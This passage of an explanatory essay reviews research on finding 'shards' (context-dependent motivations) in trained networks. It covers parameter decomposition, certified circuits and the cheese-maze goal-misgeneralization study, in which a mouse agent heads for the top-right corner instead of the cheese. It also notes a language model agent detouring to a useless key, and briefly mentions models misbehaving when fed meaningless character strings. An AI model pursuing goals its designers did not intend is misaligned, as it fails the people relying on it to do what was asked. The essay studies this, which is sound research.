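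The decomposition was less successful at reproducing the original model. With random weakening, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 27 percent of its training. When an optimizer searched for a damaging choice of weakening, the decomposition withstood the result of 20 steps but not 160. Some of the subcomponents that the method classifies as unimportant must therefore matter.

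An example from Bushnaq and colleagues shows how much the number of parts can depend on the test. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59 percent. They found six subcomponents that raise this to 90 percent when they operate on their own. Some carry the information that a princess is female to the next word, and others recognize "lost" as a verb that a pronoun often follows. But when an optimizer chose how much of the remaining subcomponents to restore, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05 percent. A set chosen to withstand this treatment contained 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability fell to 44 percent.

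Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that a weight matrix usually has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone don't determine which is right. They tested the Goodfire method on one matrix from each of three language models. They showed a language model judge five texts, four that activated one subcomponent and one that activated a different subcomponent, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The judge was right 37 percent of the time for GPT-2 small, and 20 and 22 percent for the two larger models.

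Cao and colleagues' own method links each subcomponent to a feature in the network's activations, and it scored between 57 and 68 percent. On the largest model, removing the subcomponents linked to a feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones. With the Goodfire method, removing the linked subcomponents was no more selective than random removal. These results are practical reasons to prefer one decomposition over another, but they don't show that the network can be correctly divided in only one way.

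### Why a component isn't yet a motivation

In the Goodfire model, one subcomponent responds to line breaks, another to words such as "and" and "but", and another to the word "it". The model depends on them to predict text, but they don't push toward an outcome, and the model never received a reward. In an agent that seeks juice, the same method would pick out the circuits that recognize a pouch and move the arm, along with any that favor juice, because the agent depends on all of them to get a drink.

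A subcomponent also belongs to a single weight matrix, whereas a bid for juice probably involves several layers. The Goodfire team has a method for grouping subcomponents but seldom used it, because most of them made sense individually. Grouping subcomponents that are important at the same time wouldn't be enough to find a juice-shard, because the child recognizes juice and wants it at the same time. Researchers would have to show that a group of subcomponents makes the agent more likely to choose juice, rather than better at getting it, and then connect that group to past rewards.

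Drori's proposal helps with the last step because it uses only the changes that rewards produce. If a network could already recognize juice before reinforcement learning began, and the rewards didn't change this ability, his directions would leave it out. But they would still include improvements in skill.

### Whether the division depends on the examples

Researchers often look for the circuit behind a behavior by collecting examples of it and keeping the parts of the network that matter most on those examples. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, point out that replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can change the resulting circuit unpredictably. They cite work by Méloux and colleagues in which rewording the prompts alone markedly changed the circuits found in a language model.

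Their solution is to repeat the search on many random selections of the examples. In the image experiments, they deleted each example with a probability of 0.6, ran an existing circuit-finding method on the rest, and did this 1,000 times. They kept a component only if they could be confident that it would appear in more than 95 percent of such searches. If p is the probability of deletion and τ is the required share, the decision to include a component is guaranteed not to change after up to r additions, removals or replacements of examples, where:

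r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1, so this guarantee covers only one change. With larger sets of examples, it can cover up to 59 changes.

The stable circuits were smaller and usually worked at least as well. On ImageNet images, Anani and colleagues ran only the circuit for the object shown and turned off the rest of the network. The best ordinary circuits used 70 percent of the components and were right 83 percent of the time, while the best stable ones used 34 percent and were right 95 percent of the time. However, this test uses only images that contain the object, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100 percent on crocodiles. In GPT-2 small, the stable circuits matched the ordinary ones on three language tasks with 38 to 75 percent fewer connections.

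In the circuit for digital watches, the components that dropped out mostly responded to hands and wrists, which appear in many of the photographs. But if every photograph had shown a wrist, the components that responded to wrists would have been stable too. Checking for stability can rule out components that depend on a few particular examples, but not components that respond to something present in every example.

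Researchers could test Drori's directions in the same way, by leaving out a random selection of updates, retraining the autoencoder, and keeping only the directions that reappear. But if the child's father was always there when she drank juice, every training run might produce the same combined direction for juice and company. To separate them, researchers would need new training episodes, some in which an agent gets only juice and others in which it gets only company.

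## Looking for shards in trained networks

An artificial agent that keeps collecting juice may have a juice-shard, but a habit, a fixed preference or a skill that happens to lead to juice could produce much the same behavior. Pope and Turner's definition and the objections to it suggest five criteria for telling these apart, and what a failure means depends on which criterion an influence fails.

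| Criterion | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| The influence varies with context | It is a fixed preference, which a utility function describes more simply |
| It predicts choices in new cases | The description only restates behavior that researchers have already seen |
| Altering it inside the network changes behavior | Researchers have found something that accompanies the behavior without causing it |
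| Altering it leaves general skill intact | It is part of how the agent acts, not of what it pursues |
| It matches the reinforcement history | It is a shard on Udell's definition but not on Pope and Turner's |

Probes alone can't meet these criteria, because a network might represent juice without using the representation. Researchers therefore have to change the representation and see whether the agent acts differently. A negative result is less informative than a positive one, since a backup circuit may have produced the same behavior. A positive result can also mislead, because the change may have damaged a skill the agent needs to collect juice, such as opening doors.

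Parameter decomposition might supply parts of a network to test in this way. If an influence met all five criteria, devaluation could then show whether it was a habit or depended on the value of the outcome.

### The cheese maze and the advance predictions

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports the founding experiment in the search for shards, which Turner proposed and supervised. The experiment studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze toward a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million weights, 15 convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters across an image) and no memory. At each step it receives a small picture of the whole maze and chooses to move up, down, left or right, or to stay put.

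Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The mouse always started in the bottom-left corner. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. In one version, the cheese was always in the top-right corner square during training. When Langosco and colleagues then put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the top-right corner.

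Mini and colleagues chose a less clear-cut case, in which the cheese could be anywhere in the top-right 5-by-5 region during training. The network trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, until it almost always reached the cheese. After training, when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

The team wrote down predictions before analyzing the network and invited others to do the same. Turner expected the mouse to pursue the cheese in some mazes and the top-right region in others. He also expected it to go to that region first and search for cheese there, because rewards had strengthened cheese-seeking most in that part of the maze.

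According to the essay *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), he proposed in advance a behavioral test of whether the straight-line distance to the cheese would affect the mouse's choice even after accounting for the number of steps. A planner that wanted cheese as soon as possible would care only about steps, since nearby cheese behind a wall may take a long time to reach. If visual closeness activates a cheese-shard, the straight-line distance should matter too.

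One critic objected that terms such as "motivation" were too vague for anyone to tell whether shard theory had been right. Turner agreed that the theory needed more precision, but replied that people could still grade the predictions. He admits that he forgot to record a prediction before trying the edit that produced the study's most striking result.

### Which features of the maze mattered

These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. The mouse faces a choice only if the route to the cheese splits off from the route to the top-right corner. The team called the square where the routes split the decision square. They ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 with a decision square and cheese outside the training region.

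The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. Mini and colleagues tried to beat this figure with 11 measurements of the maze. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and turns the total into a probability. The table gives each measurement's accuracy when used alone.

| Measurement | Accuracy alone (%) | Kept? |
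|---|---|---|
| Straight line from cheese to top-right region | 77.5 | No |
| Straight line from cheese to corner square | 77.3 | Yes |
| Straight line from decision square to cheese | 76.1 | Yes |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | 75.4 | Yes |
| Steps from cheese to top-right region | 73.5 | No |
| Steps from cheese to corner square | 73.2 | No |
| Distance of cheese from the bottom-left of the grid | 71.3 | No |
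| Four distances from decision square to the top right | 70.8 to 71.2 | No |

Many of these measurements overlap, which makes it hard to tell which ones matter. For example, cheese that is many steps away is usually also far away in a straight line (the two distances had a correlation of 0.89). The team therefore put the six useful measurements into one regression and repeated it on 2,000 random splits of the data. Three measurements always had an effect in the same direction. The team dropped the other three because their effects sometimes reversed, so that greater distance seemed to attract the mouse.

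Using the three remaining measurements, the regression correctly predicted 82.4 percent of choices in mazes left out of the fit, reducing the error rate from 28.6 to 17.6 percent. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was fewer steps away, closer in a straight line, or nearer the top-right corner.

The earlier essay had included a fourth measurement, the distance from the decision square to the top right. It reported that the mouse chose the cheese more often when this distance was larger. The team had expected the opposite, because a more distant square is less like the places where the mouse had earned rewards. A reader suggested that a long walk to the corner might make the corner less attractive. Further analysis convinced the team that the effect was a statistical artifact.

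The effect Turner had singled out in advance has the weakest support of the three. Removing the straight-line distance to the cheese lowered accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 percent, while removing the cheese's distance from the corner lowered it to 75.9 percent. In a second batch of 10,000 mazes, including the straight-line distance did not improve some of the regressions.

Mini and colleagues also examined 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, including the original one. In all 13, the network was less likely to seek the cheese when it was farther from the corner or more steps away. A greater straight-line distance to the cheese made cheese-seeking less likely in nine networks, had no effect in three and made it more likely in one. These regressions used only about 550 mazes each, so they could easily have missed small effects.

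There is stronger evidence that the number of steps matters, because the team also changed it directly. When they redrew the walls of a maze to lengthen the route to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the network became far less likely to pursue the cheese.

### Eleven channels and one activation

The team then looked inside the network for the cause of the cheese-seeking. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that works as a rough map of the maze. By moving the cheese around and watching the activations, they found 11 channels whose positive activations tracked the cheese's position.

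To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with activations from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the decision square in 11 percent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in the same place, and in 40 percent when the cheese was in a different place. The channels therefore affect behavior mainly through the cheese's location, although the 11 percent shows that they carry some other information.

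A broader measure gave a smaller difference. Across all the squares of 30 mazes, the replacement changed action probabilities by an average of 0.88 percent when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26 percent when it was in a random place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.60 and 0.54 percent. Turner thought the first difference was somewhat smaller than it should be if those channels tracked only the cheese. Averaging over every square can hide a large change at the few where the mouse has a choice.

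In the most striking result, the team set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to a large positive value, as if there were cheese at the corresponding place in the maze. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese.

This worked best near the route from the start to the top-right corner. Turner informally estimated that editing about 11 activations would succeed roughly half the time for the top-left corner and 14 percent of the time for the bottom-right corner.

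The later paper measured the effect more carefully. For each target square, Mini and colleagues took the probability of the correct move at every step of the direct route and calculated the geometric mean:

path score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n)^(1/n)

In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These scores reflect how likely the mouse was to make the correct move at each step, not how often it reached the target. A mouse with a 0.647 probability of moving correctly at each of ten steps would complete the route without a mistake only about 1 percent of the time, though it could still arrive after some wrong turns. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other circuits that respond to cheese.

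### Whether the channels are beliefs or motivations

A commenter on the essay asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation when it might only encode where the cheese is. Turner replied that the channel belongs to a larger circuit that attracts the mouse to wherever the cheese seems to be, and that any motivation must be made of parts that aren't motivations themselves. The team also noted that edits to channels 55 and 88 attracted the mouse in similar ways, while an edit to channel 42 seemed to work only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel might therefore feed a slightly different cheese-seeking computation.

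This is a reasonable account of the whole circuit, but the commenter's description fits channel 55 better. The edit changes where the cheese appears to be, and the rest of the network makes that location attractive.

Another intervention has the same limitation. The team recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". When they subtracted it throughout the maze, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. In many mazes, this had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect, perhaps because the network could already detect the cheese well.

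The "top-right vector" is closer to a motivation. The team obtained it by comparing a maze with a version in which the mouse could reach a square farther up in the corner. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make that less likely. When the team added this vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, both changes still had their usual effects, which suggests that the two influences are at least partly separate.

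### Cheese that the network represents but doesn't pursue

In 2024 another researcher examined how far the cheese's influence extends in the same network, using a 15-by-15 maze with no inner walls. Without cheese, the mouse clearly tended to go to the top-right corner only when it was near an edge or another corner. In the middle of the maze it had no consistent direction. When the researcher added cheese, the mouse's preferred moves changed near the cheese but hardly at all farther away.

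The researcher then trained probes to tell from a layer's activations whether the maze contained any cheese. The probes were perfectly accurate at most layers and still 90 percent accurate at the output that selects the move. In the layer where Mini and colleagues had found their 11 channels, a single activation was enough to detect the cheese. These results contradicted the original guess that later layers would lose this information when the mouse was too far away for the cheese to affect its behavior.

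Another test measured how much the cheese changed each layer's activations. The researcher left the cheese in the bottom-left corner and moved the mouse away from it along the diagonal. In the later layers, the cheese had a large effect when the mouse was next to it, but a much smaller one by about four squares away, which is only eight steps in an empty maze. This range matched the area in which the cheese changed the mouse's moves.

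When the cheese is far from the mouse, it has almost no effect on what the mouse does, even though it is in the input image and probes can detect it throughout the network. Finding a representation of the cheese therefore doesn't show that the cheese influences the mouse's actions. To measure that influence, researchers have to compare the mouse's action probabilities with and without the cheese.

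The result also shows that the relevant "context" for this network is how close the mouse is to the cheese. The cheese doesn't gain influence by becoming visible, because the whole maze is always in view.

These experiments are limited because empty mazes are very different from the ones in training, and because the researcher did not alter the network's representation of distance to test whether it causes the change in behavior. The difference in the later layers could result from the network favoring different moves.

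### Rival explanations of the mouse's behavior

Turner has concluded that the mechanisms of trained policies really do contain a blend of goals that different situations activate, and that shards are more than a good description of these policies. One of his arguments is that the mouse could not earn the training reward just by going to the top-right region, because it also had to find the cheese among as many as 25 squares there. The network therefore had to learn something about cheese. Since the mouse also goes to the top right when the cheese is elsewhere, the network must have learned something about the region too.

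Turner and colleagues at first dismissed some odd routes as exceptions. They later decided that "get cheese" and "go to the top right" were too simple, and they don't claim that the network has exactly two goals. In some mazes, the mouse stops at neither the cheese nor the top right.

An agent with one fixed way of scoring destinations could also behave differently in different mazes. Suppose the mouse values cheese at 1 and the corner at 1.5, and each step of delay multiplies a destination's value by 0.9. If the cheese is four steps away and the corner is ten, the cheese is worth 0.66 and the corner 0.52, so the mouse goes to the cheese. If the cheese is eight steps away instead, it is worth only 0.43, and the mouse goes to the corner. The mouse has the same preferences in both mazes, so finding that the number of steps affects its choice doesn't favor shard theory.

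This simple planner would not be affected by the straight-line distance to the cheese, so Turner's proposed test was a good one. But the effect of that distance turned out to be small and inconsistent across networks. The planner also doesn't explain why cheese is more attractive near the corner.

The team suggested a utility function that might explain this. The mouse would gain value at every step from being near the corner, plus a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, and it wouldn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. It would then give up less value by going to cheese near the corner. The team doubted that this function would predict the mouse's choices well but thought it deserved a fair test.

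The logistic regression is itself a single fixed formula that takes distances as inputs. To justify speaking of two influences, researchers need evidence that they can change one without changing the other. The experiments with the cheese and top-right vectors provide some of that evidence, so they are more relevant to Turner's conclusion than the behavioral statistics are.

Another possibility is that the network pursues only cheese and is bad at finding it in unfamiliar mazes. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a July 2023 study of the same network, gives some support to this view. Many channels in the last convolutional layer indicate a direction to move. That direction leads to the cheese when the cheese is in the training region, but often leads to the top right when the cheese is elsewhere. The study suggests that these channels may be unreliable in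 mazes unlike those in training.

In a comment on *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a reader suggested a different interpretation, that circuits for the cheese and the corner support different moves and the network takes the move with the stronger total support. The study's author agreed that shard theory fits well. However, the same components sometimes favor moving toward the cheese and sometimes toward the corner. They look more like a shared system for giving directions than parts of two separate shards, so any separation would have to occur earlier in the network.

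The mouse often finds its way through a complicated maze to the top-right corner, so lack of skill can't be the whole explanation. In one maze it was three squares from the cheese and still went to the corner. But a network can be good at reaching one place and bad at reaching another, especially if it never had to find cheese outside a small region.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reduces this problem by measuring preferences and capabilities separately. In its small mazes, an agent that moves at random usually reaches a goal before time runs out, but takes 96 steps on average, compared with 4 for a trained agent. Reaching an object is therefore weak evidence that an agent was pursuing it, unless the agent got there efficiently.

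For the cheese maze, the best test would be to remove the corner's pull and see whether the mouse then walked straight to distant cheese. Subtracting the top-right vector might have done this, but it didn't weaken the pull.

Another commenter predicted that a stronger agent would nearly always find the cheese, and offered an even bet that DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that builds a world model, would get it more than 90 percent of the time if trained on the same mazes. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by that and very surprised by more than 99 percent. He pointed out that even a network trained with cheese in a 15-by-15 region sometimes went to the top-right corner instead.

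### How the maze study did on the five criteria

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Varies with context | Met, most clearly for the number of steps and the cheese's distance from the corner |
| Predicts new cases | Met in new mazes of the same kind, with 82.4 percent accuracy against 71.4 |
| Changes behavior when altered | Met for the cheese, and for strengthening the pull of the corner |
| Leaves skill intact | Supported by examples |
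| Matches reinforcement history | Tested only indirectly |

The evidence on skill comes mainly from the cheese vector. After the team subtracted it, the mouse could still find its way to the top right. When they instead added random numbers of a similar size, its behavior became incoherent, so the edit was much more selective than random damage. A full test would measure how well the edited network reaches many different destinations.

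The team started with a trained network, so they could not trace the cheese channels to particular rewards. They also had networks trained with other cheese regions, and the two with the smallest regions didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 region. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that larger regions made the intended behavior more likely, though the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. These results link behavior to training history, but only for the network as a whole.

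The history criterion also raises a problem for the names "cheese-shard" and "corner-shard". Every reward in training came from reaching cheese in the top-right region, so both influences trace back to the same events. They would be subshards of one shard under Pope and Turner's definition, but the team usually groups them by outcome.

### Predicting preferences from training history

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes a larger set of maze experiments that varied the agents' reinforcement history. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained many of them on a second goal. They tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

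Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. If the two goals had a feature in common, that feature became more attractive, while the second goal's new feature became less attractive than it would have been without the earlier training. Shape usually mattered more than color.

To predict these effects, Brown and Young assume that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises its total value toward a fixed target. In the simplest case, where the agent learns about every feature equally fast and never confuses them, each of the goal's features changes as follows:

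change = (target − present value of the goal) / number of features in the goal

Suppose the target is 2 and every feature starts at 0. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 1 each. A black cross is then worth 1, so training on it adds only 0.5 each to black and cross.

| Feature | Red cross only | Red cross, then black cross | Black cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
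| Cross | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

After both stages, the agent would prefer a red ring to a black ring about 62 percent of the time, although its most recent goal was black. The effect of the early training persists, the shared feature gains strength, and the new feature gains less strength than it would have alone.

The full model allows for the fact that some features are easier to learn or to confuse than others. It uses the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the first stage did worse, but one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well.

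This is much better evidence for the history criterion than the cheese maze. But it also supports the rival view that an agent has one fixed scale of value. Using a single score for each object, Brown and Young correctly predicted, for 89.7 percent of held-out pairs, which object an agent would choose more often. They averaged over many mazes, so their results don't show whether an agent's preference changed with its distance from the objects. They also didn't look for the values inside the networks, and they trained each agent only once.

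The cheese maze could support a similar experiment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds it with simpler layouts and an adjustable probability that the cheese appears in a random location instead of a corner. Researchers could raise this probability in small steps and check both the mouse's behavior and the network's activations for signs that the cheese attracts it more and the corner attracts it less.

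### A test on a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with nearly 6,000 times as many weights as the maze network. The model received each maze as text, along with an instruction to reach a goal square, and chose one move at a time.

Some mazes contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of its attempts, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up 67 percent of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than in identical mazes without the key.

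The pull of the key depends on context and competes with the assigned goal, which makes it a plausible shard. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it arises because the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. They didn't trace the pull to any training events. If the model learned the association by predicting text, the pull would count as a shard only under Udell's broader notion of reinforcement.

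They also used a method that could help distinguish a lack of skill from a different goal. They trained probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of the maze, then checked whether its mistakes would have been sensible moves on that map. On average, 58 percent would have been, so many mistakes may come from an inaccurate map. But some wrong moves would fit a slightly inaccurate map by chance, so this figure probably overstates how many mistakes the map explains.

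Changing the model's internal map was harder than reading it. The probes could read the goal's approximate position from a single layer, but replacing activations at a single layer, at the same points in the text, did not change the model's moves. The researchers could change the moves only by replacing activations at every layer together, and only at the text of the maze or just before the model gave its move. In the cheese maze, however, changing one activation was often enough, and changes to a single layer also redirected the Sokoban network's plans. The experiments on the language model were preliminary, so a better choice of layers and positions might work. For now, its representation of the goal meets the third criterion only weakly.

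### A proposed science of motivations

*From personas to intentions* (2026) proposes a science of what motivates AI models. It starts from the problem that different motivations can produce the same behavior, which Mallen and Shlegeris's model also raises. It distinguishes a model's intentions, which are its aims in a particular episode, from the more lasting structure of drives, values and priorities that produces them. To study this structure, researchers would need evidence from inside models and experiments in which rival explanations predict different behavior.

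One of its suggestions is "inverse constitution learning". Some developers write a constitution, a document that sets out how a model should behave and which priorities come first. Researchers would instead infer a model's actual priorities from its behavior, explanations and internal activations. They might find, for example, that a model's drive to avoid harm overrides its drive to be helpful, and then predict at what point this would happen in a new situation. This would be a demanding version of the second criterion.

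The proposal also warns that some behavior has little to do with motivation. If a meaningless string of characters made a model misbehave by exploiting a weakness in how it processes text, the misbehavior would not be evidence of a shard.

The methods are at an early stage. Researchers have data on how models trade one value against another, including from experiments that vary the text, but the models of motivation fitted to these data don't yet use causal methods or evidence from activations. The proposal leaves open what the basic units will be. They might include influences that are active only in certain contexts, as in shard theory, and others that are always present. Ordinary words may not describe them well.

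One commenter who investigates misbehavior in models warned that a diagram of a model's whole motivational structure can easily become too messy to use. The commenter's group instead starts from a particular act of misbehavior and asks which motives explain it. Researchers could look for shards the same way. They could start from one puzzling choice, such as a detour to a useless key, and test which changes to the maze or the network make the detour disappear.
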